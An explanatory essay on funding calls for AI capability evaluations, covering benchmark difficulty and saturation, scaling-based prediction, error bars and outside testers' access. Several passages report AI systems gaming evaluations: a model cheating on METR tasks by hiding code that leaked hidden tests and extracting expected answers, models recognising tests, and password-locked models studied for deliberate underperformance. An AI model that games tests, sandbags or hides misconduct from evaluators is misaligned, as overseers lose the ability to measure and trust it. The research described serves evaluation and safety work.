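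Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that testers could in principle run within a year or so. For cyberattacks, experts like those in a moderately resourced state programme would use the model to attempt attacks as difficult as those of the top agencies, against consenting partners. Cheaper tests could then measure prerequisites, so that a model that failed them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. Karnofsky accepts that a model could do well on a limit eval and still be harmless. But there would be no practical way to find out, so he thinks developers should arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

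To rule in a danger, Righetti wants evidence that would persuade a sceptic, whereas Karnofsky wants a point at which the developer stops getting the benefit of the doubt. Karnofsky's standard is easier to meet, but it only works if the sceptics have agreed to it in advance. Brewer and Lawsen leaned towards Righetti's, but acknowledged in a footnote that harder tasks alone wouldn't meet it. They expected that ruling in a danger would also take more comprehensive testing, determined attempts to get the best possible performance out of the model, testing after release and close work with experts in the field. They said even that might not be enough.

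### What a benchmark needed

Applicants had to show that their tasks measured an ability directly relevant to a plausible threat. Brewer and Lawsen preferred tests of cyberoffense to tests of general programming, and thought tests of the main bottlenecks in an attack were better still. By the arithmetic above, a high score on a programming test is only weak evidence of danger, because many harmless models can program well.

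The benchmarks had to test AI agents on tasks that required them to break down complex work and handle surprises without human guidance. Open Philanthropy said it required this because most of the catastrophic risks it worried about came from agents, and agents were central to the threats it had listed.

The 2025 request required construct validity in both directions, so low scores had to indicate poor real-world performance and high scores good performance. It favored tasks that copied the work of human professionals, with the same tools where possible. It allowed credit for separate subtasks, which helps to tell weak models apart, but a model could get a high score only by finding the subtasks itself and chaining them together. The benchmark also had to include the hardest tasks that the threat required. These rules largely deal with the problem of partial credit in the 2023 call, because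 an agent that completed four-fifths of a phishing attack could earn some credit but not a high score.

Under its difficulty criterion, Open Philanthropy asked for tasks hard enough to resist saturation and give unambiguous evidence of serious risk. It said this would "likely require" tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. The launch post says "ideally", so taking experts several days was a strong preference rather than a fixed minimum, even though it comes under the heading of necessary criteria.

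FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, was one of the drafters' two examples of a challenging benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and only the hardest take several days. Most of the benchmark therefore did not meet the drafters' own standard, and it also had no link to a threat.

The remaining requirement was good scientific practice. Researchers who published a benchmark had to keep a representative test set private and measure whether models did better on the public tasks. FrontierMath shows why this is worth doing. OpenAI funded it and could see 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in its hardest tier, Tier 4, along with their solutions, which made people suspicious of OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25%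 of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The earlier GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% and 50% respectively, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there was no evidence of over-fitting.

Researchers also had to document the base model, the software around it, the prompts and any other post-training enhancements. Without these details, a score may be impossible to compare with others. In 2025, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model in Epoch AI's collection of runs had solved. The likely reason, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, is that it was the only model in the collection with a web search tool.

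Some features were optional. Open Philanthropy encouraged grantees to build tasks for Inspect, the British institute's testing software, so that other people could run them easily. It preferred fine-grained scores to pass or fail, and it favored tasks that gave the agent feedback and let it try again. It also wanted comparisons with people where relevant, often with both professionals and novices, who should have proper tools, time, training and incentives.

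Human comparisons are expensive when tasks take days. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a benchmark has 20 tasks and that three experts each spend three days on every task. That is 180 expert-days, or $180,000 at $1,000 a day, which is nearly all of the smallest grant on offer. Open Philanthropy was therefore sensible to make the comparison optional, but without one, the designer can only guess that a task takes an expert three days.

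### How long hard tests lasted

Brewer and Lawsen supported their call for hard benchmarks with two examples of rapidly rising scores. Leading models scored under 2% on FrontierMath when it came out, and by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had scored 25%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o3 scored 87.7%, compared with 56% for the best earlier model and 69.7% for experts with PhDs. They caution in footnotes that OpenAI tested o3 on FrontierMath itself, using much more computing power than earlier tests and with access to the benchmark, and that it also recruited the GPQA experts.

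Neither benchmark tests agents or measures anything dangerous. Righetti's footnotes contain more relevant cases. On tests of exploiting a common type of software memory error, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2%, while GPT-4 Turbo with better tools scored 71%. The UK institute found that LLM accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

FrontierMath is still the best record of what happened next, as long as its versions are kept separate. Epoch AI calls the original range of problems Tiers 1–3, and later added Tier 4 for exceptionally difficult problems. On 12 June 2026 it released a second version of the whole benchmark, after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, 19 were faulty, and Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7. Even the public examples had mistakes. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier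 4 (v1, old)*, several models had been giving the right answer to a misstated problem.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the first version of Tier 4. Its successors GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 31% and 38%. GPT-5.4 Pro also scored 50% on Tiers 1–3. That was the record when the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that FrontierMath's makers expected it to saturate in the next year or two.

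The hardest tier was saturated sooner than that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its new model, claimed 98% on Tier 4. That is 40 of 41 problems if the score leaves out the two public problems in the second version. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reported that by 12 September the model had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Some of the jump from 38% to 98% comes from the repaired problems rather than the better model, but the two scores alone aren't enough to work out how much.

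Tier 4 came out in July 2025, so it lasted about fourteen months. GPQA, released in 2023 with questions that take experts far less time, lasted at least as long. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credits GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but calls it clearly saturated by May 2026. Tier 4's problems take the best experts days, yet it lasted no longer, probably because it came out when models were improving faster. Expert time is also only a rough guide to how hard a problem is for an AI system, since a mathematician may need a week to find and absorb papers that a model may have already learned in training.

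The successor to Tier 4, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), doesn't use expert time at all. It contains 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had proved or disproved by August 2026. A model has to settle them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other systems solved none. This benchmark leaves far more room for scores to rise, but it is only weeks old. It also can't have a human baseline in the usual sense, because it includes only problems that no human had solved.

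Agent tasks are no longer hard enough either. The nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* mentions in passing that this measure has saturated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, presumably because too few of them are longer than that. Sixteen hours is two working days, so this supports Open Philanthropy's demand for tasks that take several days, though the need for them arose uncomfortably soon.

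Saturation matters most for cyberoffense. OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for its previous leading cyber model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, so two benchmarks of the same skill can leave very different amounts of room to measure further progress.

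Both start from a vulnerability that somebody else has found, so they don't test whether a model can find one itself, a step the drafters also found missing from Cybench. OpenAI nevertheless judged that Astra had crossed the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own safety framework, and described the model as able to find and develop exploits for previously unknown vulnerabilities. A perfect score on ExploitBench is consistent with that judgement but couldn't have established it.

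Open Philanthropy wanted difficult benchmarks both to resist saturation and to give unambiguous evidence of danger, but these goals conflict. If a benchmark contains the hardest steps of a real attack, models should saturate it at about the time they become able to carry out the attack, which is the warning it is meant to give. Saturation is a failure when the tasks are proxies, because people will then disagree about what a full score means. On this view, construct validity matters more than length. A three-day task that no attack would require is useful to testers for at most a year or so, while a shorter task that tests a real bottleneck remains informative even after every model can do it.

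In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, and Tom Adamczewski argue that saturation is less alarming than it seems and discuss how AI can speed up the building of new benchmarks. Their view is reasonable for mathematics, where a computer can often check the answers, but less reassuring for simulated network attacks, which human professionals have to design and try out, possibly for days at a time.

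In his May 2026 newsletter, Burnham also described the old approach to reasoning benchmarks, in which tasks are text-only and easy to grade, and experts can finish them in several hours and do them better than AI. He recommended giving up at least one of these four features. Brewer and Lawsen had dropped two of them more than a year earlier, when they asked for tasks that take days and agents that act through tools. They still assumed that world-class experts would set the standard for a hard task. If AI systems overtake the experts, as they did on GPQA, designers will need another way to decide how hard a task must be.

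## Research on how evaluations work and what they predict

Even a very good benchmark measures only how a model performs when it is tested. The same model may do much better six months later with better tools, and its successor may do better still. Coefficient Giving's page for the 2025 call describes capability evaluations as closer to "snapshots" of current performance than to guides to future development. This is a particular problem for if-then commitments, such as a company's promise to tighten its security when a model crosses a threshold. The company needs months to do the work, so a test that detects the crossing only afterwards comes too late.

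In the March 2025 post *Evals projects I'd like to see*, Catherine Brewer wrote that current evaluation is more like "model whispering" than science, because prompts, tools, question format and computing power all change the results.

The second funding area covered research on evaluation itself. Its questions fall into four groups: how abilities grow as developers put more resources into a model, how one ability relates to another, how to set baselines and measure performance, and how results can mislead. Applicants could study harmless abilities, such as school mathematics, if the findings could transfer to dangerous ones.

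### What a model gains after its main training

Brewer and Lawsen wanted evaluators to establish reliable upper bounds on what an agent can do within a given budget. To do that, evaluators need to know how much post-training enhancements would add to the agent's capabilities. Brewer and Lawsen asked how quickly the returns on each enhancement diminish, and which advances should lead evaluators to retest a model that is already on sale.

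Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a collaboration that included Open Philanthropy, measures the gains from enhancements made after a model's initial training. An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a new way of prompting helps as much as training with five times the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is five. The paper sorts enhancements into tool use, prompting, scaffolding (software that structures the model's reasoning), ways of choosing between several answers, and better data for fine-tuning.

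The call also cites an experiment in which METR (2024) measured these gains on GPT-4. METR had advised testers to leave a safety margin for improvements that a developer, or someone who stole the model, might make after the test, and it wanted to know how large that margin should be.

METR put together 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, repairs to broken servers and hard science questions with web access. It did not use these tasks to develop its agents. It then ran a series of increasingly strong agents on them. GPT-4 after only its main training solved 5% of the tasks in a simple agent program. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had also post-trained, solved 30% in the same program, a gain of 26 points before rounding. METR's best agent gained about as much when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

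METR then tried to improve the agent itself by adding tools for browsing and editing files, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent when using the same model, so a tester can easily lower a model's score by accident.

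METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to get dramatically better performance from a model whose developer has already trained it competently to act as an agent. But the experiment had weaknesses that could have made the gains look larger or smaller. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so better prompting would probably have shrunk the 26 points. It kept some task families only if an agent built on a GPT-4 model had solved some of their tasks, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service, and few of its tasks tested dangerous abilities. OpenAI had probably done less to optimise those abilities, so they may have had more room to improve.

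The call's summary accurately reports the 26 points and the lack of a significant gain from better agents, but it is easy to misread. Each of METR's scores has a margin of about 6 points either way. If the two errors were independent, the gain from the better agent would be 8 points, plus or minus 8.5, so the true gain could be anything from about zero to 16 points. The call also cites METR's tests of OpenAI's o1-preview, which did significantly better after METR changed its agent software, so the software's effect apparently depends on the model.

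In the March post, Brewer described a significant gap between the performance that leading companies and outside testers can get from a model, and asked for ways to measure and narrow it. Brewer also asked for a project to systematically quantify the effects of post-training enhancements and, ideally, derive scaling laws for them.

A commenter worried that this project would speed up AI progress, since post-training had no obvious limit. They preferred to track how much more people could get out of an old model as they discovered new techniques. Brewer, who evidently wrote the reply, welcomed that idea too but defended work on the newest models because it would better show the upper bound on an evaluation and the returns to further investment. Brewer would be surprised if people outside the leading companies significantly accelerated progress this way, but could see a case for keeping their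 methods private.

The commenter's premise that post-training has no clear limit supports both sides. If it's true, developers have more to gain from a survey of which methods work, but testers also need that survey more urgently because they can't set a safety margin without it. Testers could measure past gains on an old model, but that would give them only weak evidence about the next ones. I think Brewer has the better case, although it depends on the companies already knowing most of what outsiders would find, and nobody in the exchange gave evidence for that.

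### Predicting one ability from another

Many important abilities are expensive to test, so Brewer and Lawsen asked whether cheap tests could predict the results of expensive ones. Evaluators might use cheap scores to decide when to run an expensive test, or to spot a surprising model that needs a closer look. Most ambitiously, cheap tests might make some expensive ones unnecessary.

They thought the most useful existing work here included that of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Researchers normally find one by training the same kind of model at several sizes, which few universities can afford. Ruan and his co-authors instead looked for a pattern in about 100 models that other people had already built:

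1. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills. A family is a set of models built in the same way at different sizes.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three for about 97%. They interpreted the three as general ability, reasoning and programming.
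3. They found that within a family, the main component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The other two generally behave this way too. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute.
4. They used the three components to predict performance on other, often harder tasks.

The last step uses the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

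where p is the share of tasks solved, S₁ to S₃ are the model's three components, and the other terms are constants fitted to the data. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds of success on some task, and that the smallest model starts at −4. Five models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, would have log-odds of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. These lie on a straight line, so the first two models are enough to predict the third. The models' scores would be 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. These start low and then jump, which is why some researchers called such abilities "emergent" and thought them unpredictable.

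Ruan and colleagues tested this on tasks that other researchers had labelled emergent, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. For the word and language tasks, they fitted the formula to 47 models trained with no more compute than a small Llama 2 model, and it accurately predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They published their predictions in May 2024 and found that September that they matched the scores of 20 newer models well. On two benchmarks of AI agents, they predicted GPT-4's score from much weaker models, and programming skill was very important to the prediction.

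The call describes this work as showing that LLM capabilities break down into three components that scale log-linearly with compute, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The 97% figure refers to variation in eight standard tests, and a specialised skill such as finding software vulnerabilities could vary in ways those tests don't measure. The agent results also rest on very few strong models. Only GPT-4 was held out on one benchmark, and only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on the other.

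The method predicts GPT-4's performance as an agent from GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, so GPT-4 had to exist first. This makes it a good way to decide whether a new model needs an expensive test, but it forecasts future models only if their developers keep turning compute into ability at the same rate. Brewer and Lawsen wanted researchers to test the method on the next generation of models and extend it to cover post-training enhancements and the computing power that models use when answering.

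Benchmarks hard enough to resist saturation also give forecasters little data until models start to succeed. A model with a true success rate of 2% has about a 45% chance of solving none of 40 tasks, and a score of zero can't be placed on the straight line. The subtasks that Open Philanthropy allowed in its benchmarks would help, since weak models can solve some of them.

### Extending the trend

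The best-known forecasts since the call use a simpler method, which is to extend the trend in METR's estimates of successive models' time horizons. The slope of that trend depends partly on the tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

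Seven doublings would take a model from a 16-hour horizon to about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. This would take 3.2 years at 165 days per doubling, or 2.5 years at 131 days. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as its tasks saturated, and that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

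METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

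The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

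The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to grade them, so extrapolating from them greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. From June to October 2026, the length of the tasks that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is a serious objection to using the chart to forecast real work, but company data may understate what the models can do because they depend on which tasks employees choose to hand over.

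Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent from August to October reviewing Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very uncertain about that estimate.

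If that is right, the rate at which Anthropic turns compute into ability has changed, in Ruan and colleagues' terms, and a law based on compute alone would have missed the acceleration. METR warned that its index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

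### How precise a score is

Brewer and Lawsen asked for better ways to grade long tasks on a continuous scale, to measure the human effort that goes into an evaluation, and to define world-class human performance and the minimum ability needed to cause serious harm. They also wanted evaluators to adopt ordinary statistical practice, citing *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024).

Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical pool. The score on the sample estimates the score on the whole pool, which measures the skill evaluators care about. When each task is pass or fail, a score p on n independent tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

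If an agent solves 20 of 40 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25/40), or 7.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 50% plus or minus about 15 points. Narrowing this to plus or minus 5 points takes about 385 tasks, which is very expensive if an expert needs days to design each one.

This makes a big difference to an if-then commitment. Suppose a company has promised to pause if its model can do half of the tasks in the pool. If it pauses only when the whole interval lies above 50%, the model has to solve at least 26 of the 40 tasks. If it pauses whenever the interval includes 50%, 15 tasks are enough. Between 15 and 25 tasks, the company has to pause under the second rule but not the first, so a commitment that doesn't specify the rule in advance leaves the company to decide.

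Evaluators can also run each task several times. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, four runs per task halve the variance. With 40 tasks, that would narrow the interval to about 11 points either way. Unlimited runs would narrow it only to about 9 points, because they remove the random variation in the model's answers but not the variation that comes from which tasks the designers wrote.

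A score is less precise than it looks when a test's questions are related. Miller examined a multilingual test of school mathematics that asks each question in several languages, so a model that fails one version is likely to fail the others. Accounting for these groups of related questions made the standard error nearly twice as large on this test and three times as large on a reading test.

Evaluators can estimate the difference between two models more precisely by testing both on the same tasks. Models tend to do badly on the same tasks, so Miller recommends analysing the difference on each task instead of comparing two overall scores. On 40 tasks with scores near 50%, the 95% confidence interval on the difference is about 22 points either way if an evaluator ignores the pairing. Pairing cuts it to about 15 points if the models' results have a correlation of 0.5.

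Both effects bear on METR's GPT-4 experiment. Its agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired analysis, assuming a correlation of 0.5, would put the 8-point gain at plus or minus 6, which is significant. But METR's original margins may be too narrow, because it calculated them by resampling individual tasks even though the tasks came in 12 families. The experiment illustrates the need to extend statistical methods from question-and-answer tests to agents, which Brewer's March post listed as a project worth funding.

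The number of attempts allowed matters even more than these corrections. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. Its expected score is 10% with one attempt per task. With ten attempts, if one success is enough (a measure called pass@10), its expected score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Two companies could therefore publish scores 55 points apart for the same model, which is why Open Philanthropy asked evaluators to report the number of attempts.

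The right figure depends on the threat. The 65% figure applies to an attacker who can try ten times unnoticed and can tell when an attempt has worked. If the first failure alerts the target, 10% is closer. The calculation also assumes every task is equally hard for the agent. If the agent always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, extra attempts add nothing and it still scores 10%.

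### How results can mislead

The remaining questions are about errors in scores that adding more tasks can't fix. Brewer and Lawsen asked whether a developer could fine-tune a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities without anyone noticing, how jailbreaks affect performance, and how to account for leaked test questions. They suggested new versions of the best benchmarks and bounties for anyone who beat companies' reported scores. Bounties are a sensible check on claims that a model can't do something, because they give outsiders a reason to prove the company wrong.

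They also asked whether fine-tuning can reliably uncover abilities that a model doesn't show. Testers usually can't tell, because they don't know what the model can really do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding the ability themselves. They trained a model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and could measure how much each method missed because they knew how well the model did with it.

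Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example was often enough to recover most of the ability, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from one branch of mathematics also recovered ability in the others, even when the branches had different passwords.

Poor examples worked much less well. With examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often fell well short of its own best performance. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of evaluations like Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude to look for dangerous abilities.

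They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training reinforces the correct ones. This requires a way to recognise a correct answer, but no examples. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in criticising faulty code. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which was so bad at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reinforce.

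The method is least reliable when testers most need it, because nobody can write good examples for a model that is better than any human at something dangerous. Testers would have to rely on reinforcement learning, which fails if the model never tries its best answers. A real model might also hide its abilities in a more complicated way than by checking for a password. In a small experiment, models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned to hide it later. Still, the results are good evidence that testers should fine-tune a model before concluding that it lacks an ability.

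The research also partly answers the question about developers who cheat. Greenblatt and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning was enough to make a model hide its skill, but they didn't study a developer who deliberately makes the skill hard to recover.

By 2026, models recognising tests had become a practical problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced in June as its new flagship (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026), and observed that it often reasoned about the evaluation environment. Sol also cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that showed the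 expected answer.

METR estimated Sol's time horizon in three ways, depending on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate, nearly seven full-time working weeks, is about 24 times the lowest. That gap equals roughly a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The lowest estimate puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

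None of the three treatments is neutral. Counting cheating as failure understates Sol's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work, although breaking into a test environment is itself worrying if the evaluation is meant to measure hacking ability. Leaving the attempts out removes the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the resulting interval is so wide.

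METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, citing the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Brewer and Lawsen wanted measurements to support predictions, but here METR used a prediction and the developer's own figures in place of a failed measurement.

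METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could catch more serious problems. It would be more worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A test before release can't show whether a model has improved or has learned to hide its misconduct, and METR says that telling the two apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

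## Testing by outsiders when models are kept under tight security

AI companies have good reasons to restrict the deep access that METR would need. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model permanently and can run it without the company's safeguards. Every outsider with access, and every machine they use, gives thieves another way to reach the weights.

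The third funding area of the 2025 call was about the conflict between outside testing and tight security. On the call's page, Coefficient Giving says that developers who test their own models have an incentive to play down the risks, while giving outside auditors direct access can create security problems. Some companies had let evaluators test models before release, but with so little time and access that the results were rushed and uncertain. The funder did not expect even this limited access to continue under stricter security. In *Evals projects I'd like to see*, Brewer added that the field did not yet know what it should ask the companies for.

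The call asks what stands in the way of outside testing at "SL-3, SL-4, and above". These levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, and rank defences by the attackers they would probably stop. SL-1 stops amateurs, and SL-2 stops most professional hackers looking for an easy target. A company at SL-3 can probably keep out criminal syndicates and prevent its own staff from stealing the weights. At SL-4 it can probably withstand most ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, and at SL-5 most of their top-priority operations.

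Each higher security level makes an outside evaluator harder to accommodate. A company at SL-3 has to defend itself against insiders, and an evaluator who works with its internal systems is an insider whom the company didn't hire. At SL-4, a spy agency that can't break into the developer could instead target the evaluator's organisation if it holds a copy of the weights or a login to the developer's systems. The evaluator would then need security close to the developer's own, which few could afford. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research group FAR.AI, describes outside evaluators as often short of resources.

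### From an ordinary account to a copy of the weights

Many tests don't require access to a model's weights. Open Philanthropy lists six kinds of access and asks which are necessary for each kind of evaluation and which are merely useful.

| Kind of access | What an evaluator can find out | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Standard API (sending prompts over the internet, as a customer does) | How the product behaves, including whether its safeguards hold | The company can read the questions |
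| Helpful-only model (a version without the training to refuse harmful requests) | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Anyone who gets into the account has an assistant that will help with a crime |
| Fine-tuning | Whether more training brings out hidden abilities | The same training can strip out safeguards |
| Log-probabilities (the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word) | How close the model is to a right answer that it doesn't give | Rivals can use them to imitate the model |
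| Activations (the numbers inside the network while it works) | Whether something changes internally when the model recognises a test | They reveal parts of the network's design |
| Full weights | All of the above, without the company watching | Theft of the whole model |

The order is only roughly one of increasing risk, since fine-tuning is more dangerous than log-probabilities.

An ordinary account isn't enough for testing dangerous abilities because models refuse some requests. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the evaluator learns that the safeguard worked on that prompt, but not whether the model could have given the explanation. Fine-tuning can also uncover abilities that prompts don't, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with password-locked models.

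Log-probabilities help with very hard tests, on which weak models all score zero. If a model assigns a probability of 0.01% to the right answer and its successor assigns 1%, both will almost always answer wrongly, but the hundredfold rise is a warning sign that wouldn't appear in their scores.

Having the weights also helps an evaluator keep its test questions secret. Someone who tests a model through the developer's API has to show the developer the questions, which may later end up in training data, by accident or on purpose. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models they examined. Companies can promise not to store the questions, but the evaluator has to trust them. An evaluator with the weights could run the test on its own computers. Trask, Messing and colleagues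 know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights for this purpose.

### Safety cases, internal models and legal protection

Open Philanthropy asks what auditors need to know about a model's training to judge a safety case, and how strong a safety case can be at each level of access. For example, a developer might argue that its model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon. An evaluator with a standard API can confirm only that the public product gave no useful help during the tests. With a helpful-only model and fine-tuning, the evaluator can say that the best available methods didn't bring out the ability to help. To rule out that the model recognised the test and held back, the evaluator would probably also need the model's activations and facts about its training, such as whether the developer had trained it on similar tests.

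Brewer wanted someone to work out the strongest assurance possible at each level of access, the cost of going further, and the arrangements that give the most assurance for a given cost. That is a sensible framing, but the answer may be awkward if the main worry is deliberate underperformance, because low-cost access gives little assurance against it, however many tests the evaluator runs.

Models that a company uses only internally are harder for outsiders to evaluate, because no release date prompts a test and other researchers have no public version to check. The best example so far of an outside evaluation of such models is METR's review of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the acceleration METR found in Anthropic's AI development came from unreleased models, which METR knew by codenames such as Model 3. NDTV's *Anthropic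 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR also interviewed employees.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check. But in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster and so worsen the risks METR worries about. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, since the same redactions protect information that he admits is commercially sensitive. METR had already seen the evidence, so better access would not have settled the dispute, which was over what the public could see.

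The funder also asked for work on legal frameworks, liability protections and "safe channels" for evaluators and developers to work together. Much safety testing consists of trying to make a model misbehave, which companies' terms of use often forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which the call cites, proposes legal and technical protection for people who do such testing.

By late 2026, employees arguably needed protection too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account, but whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

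Shared tools would help evaluators make better use of limited access, because they would spend less of their time with a model adapting software. The funder wanted grantees to extend the testing software Inspect with realistic simulated environments for agents, convert good existing tests to it, and build tools for designing automatic graders. It also wanted guidance on issues such as how to store test data that may be dangerous or classified, and how to publish results without giving developers a dangerous ability to aim for.

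### Secure enclaves

Coefficient Giving thought that verifiable auditing could be a better approach, though it would take significant breakthroughs. In verifiable auditing, a developer proves something about its model, or runs an outsider's test in a way the outsider can check, without giving direct access to the model. Coefficient Giving listed secure enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and homomorphic encryption as possible techniques.

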